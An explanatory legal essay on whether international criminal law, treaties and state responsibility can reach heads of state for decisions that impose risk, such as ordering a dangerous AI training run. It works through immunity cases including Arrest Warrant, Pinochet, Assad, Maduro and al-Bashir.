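# Can international criminal law or treaties bind heads of state over decisions that impose risk?

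## What would have to be true for international law to bind a leader over a risk?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. For most of its history it applied only to states. If a ruler broke a treaty, the country could face a claim, but the ruler was not personally tried. That changed after the Second World War, when the victors tried German and Japanese leaders at Nuremberg and Tokyo. Since then states have built up a short list of international crimes for which individuals can go to prison. The list grew out of harms people had already suffered, such as massacres, deportations and invasions.

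Leaders also make decisions that might end in disaster for people in other countries or might cause no harm at all. A government might keep nuclear missiles on alert, pay for experiments on a dangerous virus, or build an AI system that its own engineers are not sure they can control. Whether the law can reach a leader for such a decision, before any disaster or without one, is much less settled than whether it can reach a leader for a massacre. The answer depends largely on what "bind" means.

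### Three meanings of "bind"

Most people take "binding" a leader to mean punishing the leader, which lawyers call individual criminal responsibility. A prosecutor charges the leader with a crime under international law, judges hear the evidence, and the leader goes to prison if convicted. The leader's state is not a defendant, and the conviction alone does not oblige the state to do anything.

The second meaning is state responsibility, which concerns breaches of the rules by the country itself. The standard statement of it is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the group of lawyers that the United Nations charges with putting international law into written form. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. For a president's conduct, attribution is the easier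 of these two conditions to meet, because the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, whatever the organ's rank and even when the office-holder exceeds their legal powers.

The state then has to stop the breach, give assurances against repetition if the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation for any injury. The duty to stop does not depend on injury, so a state whose dangerous programme breaches an obligation has to end the programme even if nobody has come to harm. But if the obligation is to prevent a particular event, the state breaches it only when the event happens. The Commission's articles cover only the consequences of a breach, so the obligation itself has to come from another source. For dangerous technology the main candidate is due diligence, a duty to make all reasonable efforts to prevent harm.

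The remaining meaning is state liability, under which a state pays for damage even though it broke no rule, usually because it joined a treaty that requires payment. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects is the standard example. The risky activity remains lawful, and the state owes nothing until damage occurs.

One set of events can trigger more than one of these. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, according to Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026), an opinion piece. Two years earlier the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had applied for an arrest warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, the general leading Myanmar's government, alleging the crimes against humanity of deportation and persecution. The Commission's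 articles leave the responsibility of individuals open, so a finding against the state neither convicts nor clears its leader. Both cases concerned people who had already been killed or displaced, so no judge had to put a value on a probability.

### Treaties and custom

A treaty is a written agreement between states. It binds the states that join it but does not ordinarily bind their presidents as individuals. It applies to a president personally only if it defines crimes and sets up a court to try them, or if it requires member states to make some conduct a crime under their own national law. The Rome Statute of 1998 defined crimes and created the International Criminal Court (ICC) to try them.

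Customary international law is the unwritten part of international law. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule exists where there is a general practice that states accept as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and states must follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation rather than habit alone. The practice need not be old, so custom could in principle form around a technology that has existed for only a few years.

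A resolution of an international organisation or conference cannot create a customary rule on its own, however many governments vote for it, although it can serve as evidence of one. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is also not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting, subject to a reservation for peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which no state may depart. The governments best placed to build a dangerous technology presumably have the most reason to object to rules about it.

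### Two courts in The Hague

The ICC and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) do different work, though both sit in The Hague and their names are easily confused.

The ICC tries people. Its jurisdiction extends only to "natural persons", in the words of the Rome Statute as published by the International Criminal Court (2021), so neither a state nor a company can be the defendant. It can try four crimes:

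- genocide, meaning acts such as killing that aim to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part;
- crimes against humanity, meaning acts such as murder or deportation within a widespread or systematic attack on civilians;
- war crimes;
- aggression, roughly the use of armed force against another state in clear violation of the UN Charter.

A case can start when a member state or the UN Security Council refers a situation to the prosecutor, or when the prosecutor opens an investigation with the judges' permission. The Security Council can also halt a case for twelve months at a time. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) describes the ICC as a court of last resort. If a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting the same case, the ICC cannot pursue it.

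The International Court of Justice, the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, hears disputes between states. Only states can be parties, so individuals can neither sue nor be prosecuted there, though a state may take up a complaint by one of its nationals against another state. According to the court's introduction to its work, it cannot open a case on its own initiative, and both states must have consented to its jurisdiction. They can consent in three ways: by a special agreement to submit a particular dispute, by joining one of the more than 300 treaties with a clause that sends disputes to the court, or by a standing declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction in disputes with other states that have made one. States may attach reservations to these declarations that exclude whole categories of dispute.

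An ICJ judgment binds the parties, and they cannot appeal. The court also gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies and agencies, which can usually decide whether to act on the advice.

### Risk-imposing decisions

A risk-imposing decision is one that exposes other people to possible serious harm without their consent, whether or not the harm occurs. Cases where no harm occurs are the difficult ones for lawyers. Most countries punish a drunk driver who gets home safely, because the driver still endangered everyone on the road. International law has much less experience with heads of government whose decisions endanger people but cause no harm.

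Some examples:

- Nuclear weapons. A leader keeps missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty judged the alarm to be false, and nothing happened, but people in both countries and well beyond them had been in danger.
- Pathogen research. A health ministry pays for work that makes a flu virus spread more easily between mammals, in the hope of learning which strains to watch for. A virus that escaped from the laboratory would not stop at the border.
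- The climate. A government licenses a new generation of coal plants, or starts spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Coal fits the definition less neatly, since much of the harm is close to certain and no single leader's decision accounts for more than a small part of it.
- AI. A government orders the training of a system more capable than any before it, without a reliable way to keep the system under control. Expert estimates of the danger differ so widely that a leader can nearly always find an adviser with a lower number.

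The definition is deliberately neutral, because governments impose risks every day, for instance by licensing airports and chemical plants, and most of those decisions are defensible. A decision may deserve blame when the risk is unjustified. Lawyers call it recklessness when someone knowingly takes an unjustified risk without intending the harm. Reasonable people disagree about how large a benefit justifies a given risk, and about who should judge. Consent is also a problem, especially for foreigners exposed to the risk, who unlike citizens of a democracy cannot vote out the government that imposed it.

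### Four conditions for personal liability

Sending a leader to prison over such a decision takes four things, all of them at once:

1. a crime that covers the conduct;
2. a court with jurisdiction;
3. no immunity;
4. custody of the accused.

International law has no general crime of recklessness with other people's lives. The ICC can convict a leader only if the conduct fit the definition of one of the court's four crimes when it took place. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to read those definitions strictly, not to extend them by analogy, and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. A prosecutor therefore cannot argue that risking a million lives should count as murder because it is as bad. States also cannot create a new crime after a disaster and have the ICC apply it to the leader who caused it. Whether an existing crime covers creating a risk depends on its exact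 definition, including what the accused must have known or intended.

National courts, in the leader's own country or elsewhere, may have jurisdiction. The ICC generally has it only if the conduct occurred on the territory of a member state or the accused is a national of one, unless the Security Council refers the situation. A non-member can also accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration. Myanmar is not a member, but the court gained jurisdiction because Myanmar's army drove many Rohingya across the border into Bangladesh, which is a member.

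A risk provides a weaker basis for territorial jurisdiction. The order, the laboratory and the staff may all be in one country, and until something goes wrong it is hard to identify anything that has happened in another. The rule for aggression is stricter. Unless the Security Council refers the situation, the ICC cannot try nationals of a non-member state for that crime, wherever they acted.

Membership therefore matters a great deal, and it is changing. The court had 125 members when they met in December, according to *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). The United States is not a member and disputes that the ICC has any jurisdiction over the nationals of non-members. It has announced sanctions against the court that are due to take effect in April 2027. By September 2026, Quell reported, Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and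 Chad had announced that they would leave. Later that month the Pacific island state of Naoero, long known in English as Nauru, heeded an American call to leave, according to Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC as world leaders rally* (2026). Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger gave formal notice in June 2026, and their withdrawals take effect a year later (Amnesty International, 2026). Mali's withdrawal will not affect matters already before the court.

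Head of state immunity also protects a country's leader from the courts of other countries. Personal immunity covers everything a leader does while in office, and after they leave, functional immunity still covers their official acts. An order to a state laboratory looks very much like an official act. How far either immunity applies before an international court is a separate dispute.

Custody is the condition that depends least on law, and it may well be the hardest of the four to meet. The Rome Statute provides for trial in the presence of the accused, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) has no police force, so it relies on governments to arrest people and hand them over. In late 2026 its website listed 76 defendants, 34 of them at large. A president who commands the army and stays in the country is unlikely to be arrested while in power.

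Different people control each condition. Diplomats negotiate the definitions of crimes, governments decide whether to join a court, judges rule on immunity, and some country's police have to make the arrest. A reform that fixes one condition may leave the others unchanged. A new treaty crime of endangerment, for example, would not help bring a sitting president to The Hague. Holding the state responsible requires an obligation and a breach of it, but not custody of the leader. The ICJ can hear the dispute only if both states consent.

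### The president and the laboratory

Imagine a serving president who wants the government's own AI laboratory to train a new system. Advisers warn the president in writing that the system has a 10 percent chance of causing mass deaths abroad, and recommend a two-year delay. The president orders the training anyway.

If "mass deaths" means a million deaths, a 10% chance of them gives the order an expected toll of 100,000 lives. That is more than ten times the number killed at Srebrenica in 1995, a massacre for which an international tribunal convicted several people of genocide. But the advisers' estimate also means a 90% chance that nobody dies. The president does not want anyone to die, and could not name anyone the order will kill.

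Small changes to the facts could matter a lot. The training run may end safely or in disaster. The country may or may not belong to the ICC. The laboratory might be a private company acting with informal approval from the president's office, in which case the state is responsible for the company's conduct only if the company was in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A second group of advisers might have put the chance of disaster at 1 percent. And the president may be refusing to wait because a rival government is a year behind, has had much the same advice, and shows no sign of stopping.

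## Can another country's courts try a head of state?

Suppose the president who ordered the training run attends a summit abroad, and a prosecutor there has seen the advisers' memo and wants the president arrested. While the president is in office, the police almost certainly can't lawfully make the arrest. Once the president has left office, whether they can depends mainly on the charge. The difference comes from two separate rules of customary international law, personal immunity and functional immunity.

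### Personal and functional immunity

| | Personal immunity | Functional immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers | Any official, serving or former |
| Acts it covers | All acts, official or private, including those from before the person took office | Only acts in an official capacity |
| When it ends | When the person leaves office | It does not end |
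| Who can waive it | The official's state | The official's state |

A prime minister who committed a robbery as a student is therefore safe from foreign courts only until their term ends. A former president who signed an order to the army can rely on functional immunity for life, but one who ran a private fraud while in office loses all protection on leaving office. These immunities stop other countries' courts from hearing the case but don't make the conduct lawful, so the leader's own courts can still try them if national law allows it.

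The immunity belongs to the state, so a government can waive a former leader's protection without the leader's consent. Honduras extradited its former president Juan Orlando Hernández to the United States in 2022, and a New York jury convicted him of drug trafficking, though President Trump later pardoned him. Just Security's *Head of State Immunity and Maduro on Trial* warns that extradition can become a convenient way for a government to get rid of its political rivals.

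Governments accept these rules for several reasons. States are legally equal, and by an old principle equals do not judge one another. Leaders also have to travel and negotiate, which would be hard if any prosecutor could detain them at the airport. Finally, every government wants to protect its own leader. This last reason may matter most for decisions about risk, since nearly all governments impose some risk on foreigners and few would want a foreign prosecutor to decide which risks were unjustified.

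### Belgium's warrant for a foreign minister

The leading judgment on personal immunity concerned a foreign minister. On 11 April 2000 a Belgian investigating judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judge alleged that Yerodia had made speeches in 1998 inciting people to kill Tutsi, and charged him with war crimes and crimes against humanity. Belgian law at the time let the country's courts try such crimes wherever they took place, and expressly set immunity aside. Congo sued Belgium at the ICJ in the *Arrest Warrant* case.

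In February 2002 the ICJ ruled for Congo by thirteen votes to three. The judges reasoned that a foreign minister has to travel and represent the country, and that an arrest abroad prevents this whether the charge concerns an official act or a private one. Desierto recounts in *Symposium on Prosecuting Heads of State for International Crimes* that the court examined how states had behaved and was "unable to deduce" any exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity. Belgium had to cancel the warrant, although Yerodia was no longer foreign minister by then.

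The court denied that immunity meant impunity, and gave four situations in which a foreign minister may still face trial:

1. in the courts of their own country;
2. in foreign courts, if their own state waives the immunity;
3. in foreign courts after they leave office, for acts before or after their term, or for private acts during it;
4. before certain international courts that have jurisdiction.

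The third item omits official acts during the term of office, when leaders do most of what anyone would want to prosecute. According to Eboe-Osuji (2025), in *Personal Immunity in National Prosecutions of International Crimes*, the court apparently held that a former minister remains immune for those acts. In a separate opinion, three ICJ judges noted a growing view that serious international crimes are not official acts, because they are neither normal functions of a state nor things that only a state can do. That view would avoid immunity for such crimes, but it would not help prosecute the president in the example, since paying for research at a state laboratory is a normal function of a state.

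Eboe-Osuji, a former president of the ICC, thinks the ICJ was wrong about serving leaders too. He argues that no office-holder is indispensable, since leaders die or are impeached and successors take over. He also points out that the 1948 Genocide Convention requires states to punish even "constitutionally responsible rulers" for genocide, and that it lists the courts of the country where the genocide took place among those that can try them. A ruler who organised a genocide in a neighbouring country would then have to answer to that country's courts. He faults the ICJ for overlooking the law under which the Allies tried war criminals in occupied Germany after 1945. That law denied heads of state any protection, and he considers the tribunals that applied it to have been national courts.

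These are serious objections, but states have mostly accepted the ICJ's rule. Although Miguel Manero de Lemos doubts that the rule was ever as broad as the ICJ held, he acknowledges in Völkerrechtsblog's *Head of State Immunity* (2026) that most scholars, courts and states have embraced it over the past two decades. Eboe-Osuji's argument also covers only international crimes, so even if it succeeded, a serving leader who lost immunity from a charge of genocide would still be immune from a charge of recklessness.

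### Pinochet and the Torture Convention

Augusto Pinochet led Chile's military government from 1973 to 1990. In October 1998, while he was in London for medical treatment, British police arrested him at the request of a Spanish judge who wanted to try him for torture, murder and other crimes. As a former head of state, he no longer had personal immunity. The dispute was over whether functional immunity still covered what his security services had done to prisoners, allegedly on his orders.

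The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, had to rehear the case because one of the judges had not disclosed links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the proceedings. In March 1999 six of the seven judges decided that Pinochet had no immunity from some of the torture charges. They gave separate reasons, but the most influential argument rests on the 1984 UN Convention against Torture and is roughly as follows.

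1. The Convention defines torture as severe pain or suffering that someone acting in an official capacity inflicts, instigates or knowingly allows. Torture in this sense is always official.
2. A member state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory has to prosecute or extradite them.
3. If functional immunity covered torture, every foreign official who met the definition would also be immune, from the guard in the cell to the former ruler who gave the order. The duty to prosecute foreign torturers would then be nearly empty.
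4. States that joined the Convention must therefore have agreed not to claim functional immunity for torture against one another.

The argument works only between states that have joined the Convention. Spain and Chile had already joined when the United Kingdom ratified it on 8 December 1988, so Pinochet had no immunity for torture committed from that date. Most of the charges concerned earlier years and failed, largely because torture abroad had not been a crime in British law until September 1988. Lord Goff dissented because he thought a state gives up immunity only in express words, and the Convention has none on the subject. In March 2000 the British home secretary let Pinochet go home on health grounds. Pinochet died in 2006 without a conviction.

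Pinochet would have been immune even for torture if he had still been in office. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech, saw no reason to lift his functional immunity for murder, since nobody had pointed to a treaty that removed it. A former leader may therefore be tried abroad for torture but not for murder. The difference is that a treaty defines torture as something officials do and binds states to prosecute it, whereas no treaty in force does the same for endangering the public.

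### The International Law Commission's nine crimes

The International Law Commission has spent almost twenty years trying to write down the rules on officials' immunity. On 15 May 2026 it adopted a complete set of 17 draft articles on second reading, the last stage of its drafting, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The articles confirm personal immunity for the three high offices, with no exception for any crime.

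By contrast, draft article 7 (article 6 in the final numbering) removes functional immunity for nine crimes. The wording published in the United Nations' *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (2025) lists genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. The last three were late additions.

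None of the nine crimes is defined as creating a risk. The article takes its definitions from the rest of international law, and those mostly concern harm already done, such as killing, torture, enslavement or invasion. A few war crimes come closer, such as medical experiments that seriously endanger a prisoner's health, but they require an armed conflict. A president who risks a million lives in peacetime does not obviously commit any of the nine. If the president has committed none of them, the Commission's text would leave his or her functional immunity in place for life.

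In 2016 the Commission's rapporteur on the subject, Concepción Escobar Hernández, proposed another exception that looks more likely to cover decisions that impose risk. It would have lifted immunity for crimes that injure people or damage property in the prosecuting state, but only if the official was in that state at the time. That condition would have excluded a leader who gave the order from their own country, and the Commission did not adopt the proposal.

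The Commission usually works by consensus, but even the short list divided it, and it put this article to a recorded vote on 28 April 2026, as it had in 2017. Governments including those of the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom have objected over the years that the article does not reflect customary law, because too few national courts have tried foreign officials for such crimes. Some also fear politically motivated cases against their own people. The Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) describes the dispute as one over whether the article writes down existing law (codification) or proposes new law (progressive development). Courts can rely on the article now if it codifies custom, but if it is a proposal, it binds only states that later agree to it.

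The draft articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly and its member governments will decide whether they become one, and that can take a long time. For example, the Commission finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001, and they are still not a treaty.

Much of the rest of the text is procedure. A state that takes a foreign official into custody has to tell the official's government immediately, and that government can then invoke the immunity or waive it. In *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, Fife (2026), the drafting committee's chair, described a debate over whether invoking immunity should have consequences for the government. In a 2008 judgment between Djibouti and France, the ICJ remarked that a state claiming immunity for one of its organs takes on responsibility for any wrongful act involved. The committee considered adding a provision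 on this and decided that the question needed more study. If the remark is right, a government that protects its former president by calling the training order an official act also accepts the order as its own, which would make it easier for another country to pursue a claim against the state.

### Assad and the question of recognition

In November 2023 French investigating judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, over chemical attacks near Damascus that killed more than a thousand people in August 2013. A Paris appeal court upheld the warrant in June 2024. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Russia before the case had been heard by the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters.

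The Court of Cassation annulled the warrant in July 2025. Assad had been in office when the judges issued it, and the court found no exception to a serving leader's immunity even for crimes against humanity. It also rejected an argument from recognition. France had stopped treating Assad as Syria's legitimate leader in 2012, so one could say that in French eyes he was no longer head of state. The court answered that if immunity depended on recognition, every state would have a "discretionary power to authorise criminal proceedings" against foreign heads of state, in the translation given by the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?*

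This helped Assad little, because he was no longer president by then. On the same day, in a case about a former governor of Syria's central bank, the court held that functional immunity does not cover genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. French judges signed a new warrant for Assad within days. The two decisions fit the Commission's draft closely, and the one about the former governor adds to the national practice that critics of draft article 7 had called too limited.

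### Noriega and Maduro

American courts have treated recognition differently. The United States invaded Panama in December 1989 and took its military ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Florida, where a jury convicted him of drug trafficking in 1992. Noriega claimed head of state immunity, but the US government had not recognised him as head of state, and a federal appeal court rejected the claim. In a passage quoted by Just Security, the judges noted that he had never been Panama's constitutional leader, that Panama had not sought immunity for him, and that the charges concerned his "private pursuit of personal enrichment".

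Nicolás Maduro's case is harder. He became president of Venezuela in 2013 by constitutional succession and was still running the government when US forces seized him and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors in New York charged him with conspiring to commit narco-terrorism and to import cocaine, and with weapons offences. In October 2026 they added torture charges, accusing the couple of heading a system of repression whose victims included several Americans, according to the Associated Press's *New US indictment charges Maduro with overseeing machine of repression* (2026). Both deny the charges.

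The raid itself probably won't stop the trial, although posts on both the Transnational Litigation Blog and Just Security describe it as a plain violation of international law. The US Supreme Court has held since 1886 that a forcible abduction does not deprive a court of jurisdiction, and international law has a similar principle. Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, after its agents had kidnapped him in Argentina. A sufficiently powerful state can therefore take a leader by force, without another government's cooperation, and still try them.

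Maduro's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the indictment. They claim personal immunity based on the *Arrest Warrant* judgment. As a fallback, they claim functional immunity because the indictment refers to acts such as issuing diplomatic passports and deploying the military (JURIST, *Ousted Venezuelan president Maduro and wife move to dismiss drug trafficking indictment*, 2026). The Transnational Litigation Blog responds to the functional immunity claim that abusing an office to commit a crime does not make the crime an official act, and that drug trafficking is also illegal in Venezuela.

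Maduro's lawyers also argue that the torture charge supports his immunity, according to *Jueza de Nueva York evaluará inmunidad de Maduro el 17 de diciembre* in CiudadCCS, a pro-Maduro newspaper in Caracas. Under American law only a person acting with public authority can commit torture, so they say that charging him with it amounts to admitting that he acted as an official. The House of Lords considered much the same point in *Pinochet* in 1999 and reached the opposite conclusion. Venezuela and the United States have both joined the Torture Convention, so on that reasoning the official character of torture would not protect a former president. If Maduro were still president, he would have personal immunity whether or not he acted as an official.

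Maduro's immunity therefore depends mostly on whether he counts as a head of state. Prosecutors argue that the United States has not recognised him as one since January 2019 and that only the US president can decide whom to recognise, according to the journalist Olivia Torres in *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro and Cilia Flores' Immunity* (1 December 2026). They also say that Venezuela never claimed immunity for him, according to La Prensa's *Estados Unidos rechaza la inmunidad de Maduro* (2026). The defence replies that Venezuela's ambassador raised the matter at the UN Security Council two days after the raid.

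As of early December 2026, no judge had ruled on any of this. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who had handled the case from the start, died in October. His successor, Analisa Torres, is due to hear the immunity arguments on 17 December. If she rejects them, the trial is set to open on 14 June 2027 (Xinhua, *Maduro's defense lawyers asks U.S. to drop torture charge*, 2026).

According to Just Security, an American judge will probably treat the US government's non-recognition of Maduro as decisive, even though under international law no single country's view can settle who is a head of state. The evidence on his standing abroad is mixed. The US State Department counts more than 50 countries that did not recognise him. His lawyers note that only five states, including the United States, opposed his government's credentials at the UN in December 2025.

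The Transnational Litigation Blog argues that Maduro would not qualify for immunity even under a test that ignored recognition. The International Law Commission wrote in 2022 that personal immunity belongs only to people who actually hold the office, and Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's former vice-president, has been acting president since January. But Maduro stopped governing because American soldiers captured him, and if that is enough to end his immunity, a state could remove any leader's immunity by kidnapping them. The defence wants the court to assess his immunity as of the moment of capture.

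### Is the rule weakening?

Manero de Lemos thinks the immunity of heads of state may be weakening, or that it was never absolute. Lawyers often trace the immunity of foreign sovereigns to *Schooner Exchange*, an 1812 American case about a French warship in Philadelphia, but he points out that the Supreme Court linked the exemption to friendly behaviour. In 1945 a commission of sixteen states, including the United States, endorsed war crimes charges against Hitler while he was still in power. In the past few years, France, Argentina, Venezuela and Turkey have started cases against heads of state or government. On this view, the trial in New York adds to a practice that is slowly weakening the rule.

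The other reading is that the United States has broken or sidestepped the rule but the rule still holds, and the evidence so far favours this reading. The prosecutors argue that Maduro is not a serving head of state. They have not argued that an American court may try one. In July 2026 the same administration asked a court in Florida to grant Rodríguez immunity in a civil suit by three Americans who say they were tortured in Venezuelan prisons, Briceño (2026) reported. In 2022 a US court dismissed a suit against the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, after the Biden administration had confirmed his immunity, Firstpost noted. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the ICJ wrote that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent breach by appealing to exceptions within the rule. In the French case on Manero de Lemos's list, the country's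 highest court also upheld a serving leader's immunity.

The exception could still do a lot of damage. If an American judge accepts that non-recognition is enough, other governments can do the same by withdrawing recognition from a leader, seizing them and putting them on trial. This method would be a poor way to restrain dangerous technology, because only a state strong enough to take a foreign leader by force can use it, and the leaders with the largest nuclear arsenals or AI programmes are among the hardest to seize. The prosecutor would also have to overcome functional immunity, which is a bigger obstacle to prosecuting an order to a state laboratory than to prosecuting cocaine trafficking.

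## Does a leader's immunity end before an international court?

When the ICJ ordered Belgium to cancel its warrant in 2002, it accepted that a serving minister could still face trial before "certain international criminal courts", such as the ICC. It did not explain why the ICC differs from a Belgian court. Lawyers have argued about the reason ever since, and the answer determines which courts can try which leaders. If the president in the example governs a country that never joined the ICC, some explanations would allow a trial during the president's term and others would rule it out.

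### Articles 27 and 98

Two articles of the Rome Statute seem to conflict. Under Article 27, a person's official position does not affect their criminal responsibility, and any immunity attached to it "shall not bar the Court from exercising its jurisdiction". Under Article 98(1), however, the ICC may not ask a country to hand someone over if doing so would breach another state's immunity, unless that state agrees to waive it.

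The conflict arises over arrests because the ICC relies on governments to make them. Suppose its judges issue a warrant for the president of a non-member, who flies to a summit in a member state. Article 27 lets the judges try the president, but the host's police have to make the arrest, and the host normally owes the president's country a duty not to arrest its leader. If that duty still applies when the police are acting for the ICC, Article 98 bars the court from requesting the arrest, and the host cannot lawfully hand over a president whom the court has the power to try.

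Lawyers call the relationship between the court and a state "vertical" and that between the two states "horizontal". Few now doubt that the ICC may issue a warrant for a serving leader, and most of the dispute is about the horizontal relationship.

Article 98(2) protects agreements that require a "sending State" to consent before a host state surrenders one of its people. Lawyers usually take this to cover agreements about troops stationed abroad. After 2002 the United States used it to obtain promises from about a hundred governments not to hand Americans to the ICC, and lawyers dispute how many of those promises it covers.

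### Three explanations, tested on a non-member

One theory is that leaders never had personal immunity before international courts, because that immunity rests on the equality of states and an international court is not a state. On this theory, a host state that arrests a leader on the court's behalf is only assisting the court.

Another theory is that a state consents to the loss of immunity when it joins the Rome Statute. By accepting Article 27, it gives up its own leader's protection before the court and against arrest by other member states.

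The third relies on the UN Security Council, whose binding decisions every UN member must carry out. If the Council refers a situation to the ICC and orders a government to cooperate fully, the government can't obey the order and also insist on its president's immunity.

| Why immunity falls away | Leader of a member state | Leader of a non-member that the Security Council has ordered to cooperate | Leader of a non-member, no referral |
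|---|---|---|---|
| It never existed before international courts | No immunity | No immunity | No immunity |
| The state gave it up by joining | No immunity | Immunity remains | Immunity remains |
| The Security Council removed it | Not relevant | No immunity | Immunity remains |

Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu both belong in the last column. So would any leader of the United States or China. Both countries, like Russia, can veto a Security Council referral of their own officials. Whether immunity ends for leaders of the governments with the largest nuclear arsenals and AI programmes therefore depends on the first theory, which is also the most contested.

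### Jordan and Omar al-Bashir

In March 2005 the Security Council referred the situation in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the ICC. Sudan was not a member of the court, but the Council decided that its government "shall cooperate fully" with it. The ICC later issued two warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. On 29 March 2017 he attended an Arab League summit in Jordan. Jordan had been a member of the ICC since 2002, but it let him leave.

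ICC judges had already criticised other hosts for the same thing, but their reasons kept changing. In a 2011 case about Malawi, one chamber found that customary law gives leaders no immunity from international courts. Later chambers abandoned that reasoning. The chamber that ruled against Jordan in December 2017 found no such rule in customary law and relied instead on the Rome Statute and the Security Council's order.

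Jordan appealed. The appeal judges heard argument for five days, including from the African Union, the Arab League and a group of law professors. They then ruled unanimously, in the ICC's *Judgment in the Jordan Referral re Al-Bashir Appeal* (2019), that Jordan should have arrested al-Bashir. They used all three theories:

1. **Custom.** The judges found no state practice, and no sense of legal obligation among states, to support immunity before an international court. They cited the Nuremberg Charter, the statutes of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and a 2004 decision upholding the Sierra Leone court's warrant for Charles Taylor, whom it had charged while he was president of Liberia. They also put the burden of proof on Jordan. Nobody had to prove an exception for international courts, they reasoned, because Jordan had not shown that the rule ever extended to them.
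2. **Consent.** Article 27 covers arrest as well as trial, and it applies between member states as well as between each member and the court. Otherwise a member could use a host's duty to protect its leader to block a trial that it had itself accepted. Article 98 creates no immunity of its own. It requires the court to check whether one exists, and if none does, there is nothing to waive.
3. **The Security Council.** The order to "cooperate fully" matches the wording of the members' own duty in Article 86. The judges concluded that Sudan had the same duties of cooperation as a member, including under Article 27, although it had not become one.

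Jordan would therefore have lost even if the judges were wrong about custom. By three votes to two, however, the appeal judges reversed the lower chamber's decision to report Jordan to the Security Council and to the Assembly of States Parties, the body in which the court's members meet. They did so because the chamber had wrongly concluded that Jordan never sought consultations with the court, according to the ICC's *Al-Bashir Case* (2019). The Coalition for the ICC (2019) reported that Sudan's army had removed al-Bashir from power the month before the ruling, and that by mid-April he was in solitary confinement in a Khartoum prison.

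### Objections to the judgment

Jordan had argued that the Security Council's resolution placed duties on Sudan alone and did not mention immunity. On this view, the Council must say so expressly if it wants to remove a president's protection against arrest by other countries. The judges replied that Sudan would hardly be cooperating fully, as the resolution required, if it could invoke immunity to keep its president out of court. They also noted that a UN commission of inquiry had already identified senior officials as possible suspects, so the Council could foresee that its referral might lead to a case against them. The resolution's silence is weaker evidence of the Council's intent than an express waiver would be, but the order to cooperate would have achieved little on Jordan's reading.

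The finding on custom is easier to attack. One of its most useful critics is Claus Kreß, a German lawyer and professor who had argued before the judges for the result they reached. In *Preliminary Observations on the ICC Appeals Chamber’s Judgment of 6 May 2019* (2019), he supports the finding but doubts parts of the reasoning.

Some of the historical evidence is ambiguous. Under the Nuremberg Charter, for instance, a defendant's position as head of state did not free them from responsibility. But a person can be responsible for a crime and still be temporarily immune from trial, so a clause about responsibility does not necessarily remove personal immunity. Kreß concedes that the materials can be read this way, but he thinks the history better fits a wider reading, in which personal immunity is removed too. When Britain and France pressed for a trial of the former German emperor after the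 First World War, they made clear that the principle would also cover rulers still in office. The United States resisted then but had changed its mind by 1945.

His main objection is about which courts qualify. The ICJ had written of "certain" international criminal courts, but the appeal judges dropped that word. In a separate opinion, four of the five defined an international court as any judicial body that acts for two or more states. On that definition, France and Germany could set up a joint court and try a foreign president whom neither could try alone. This conflicts with an old legal principle that nobody can transfer more rights than they have. Opponents of the judgment apply the same principle to the ICC itself, which they regard as a pool of its members' national powers. They argue that if no member can try Putin alone, the 125 members can't do so together.

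Kreß answers that the ICC's power to punish does not come from its members. It belongs to the international community as a whole and arose through custom, and the Rome Statute only supplied a court to use it. He accepts that national courts also act for that community when they try a foreigner for genocide. States nevertheless kept immunity in national courts, because a single government might abuse a trial for political ends. An international court escapes the objection only if its design protects it from such abuse. For a court created by treaty, he sets four conditions:

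- states negotiated the treaty in a forum open to the whole world;
- any state may join;
- the court meets international standards of fair trial;
- it tries only crimes that already exist under customary law.

In his view, the ICC passes even without Russia, India and the United States as members, because those countries helped form the custom it enforces. This is a better argument than the judges' own because it explains why a court of two states would not be enough. But it still requires non-members to accept that a court they declined to join speaks for a community they belong to, which several of them plainly do not accept.

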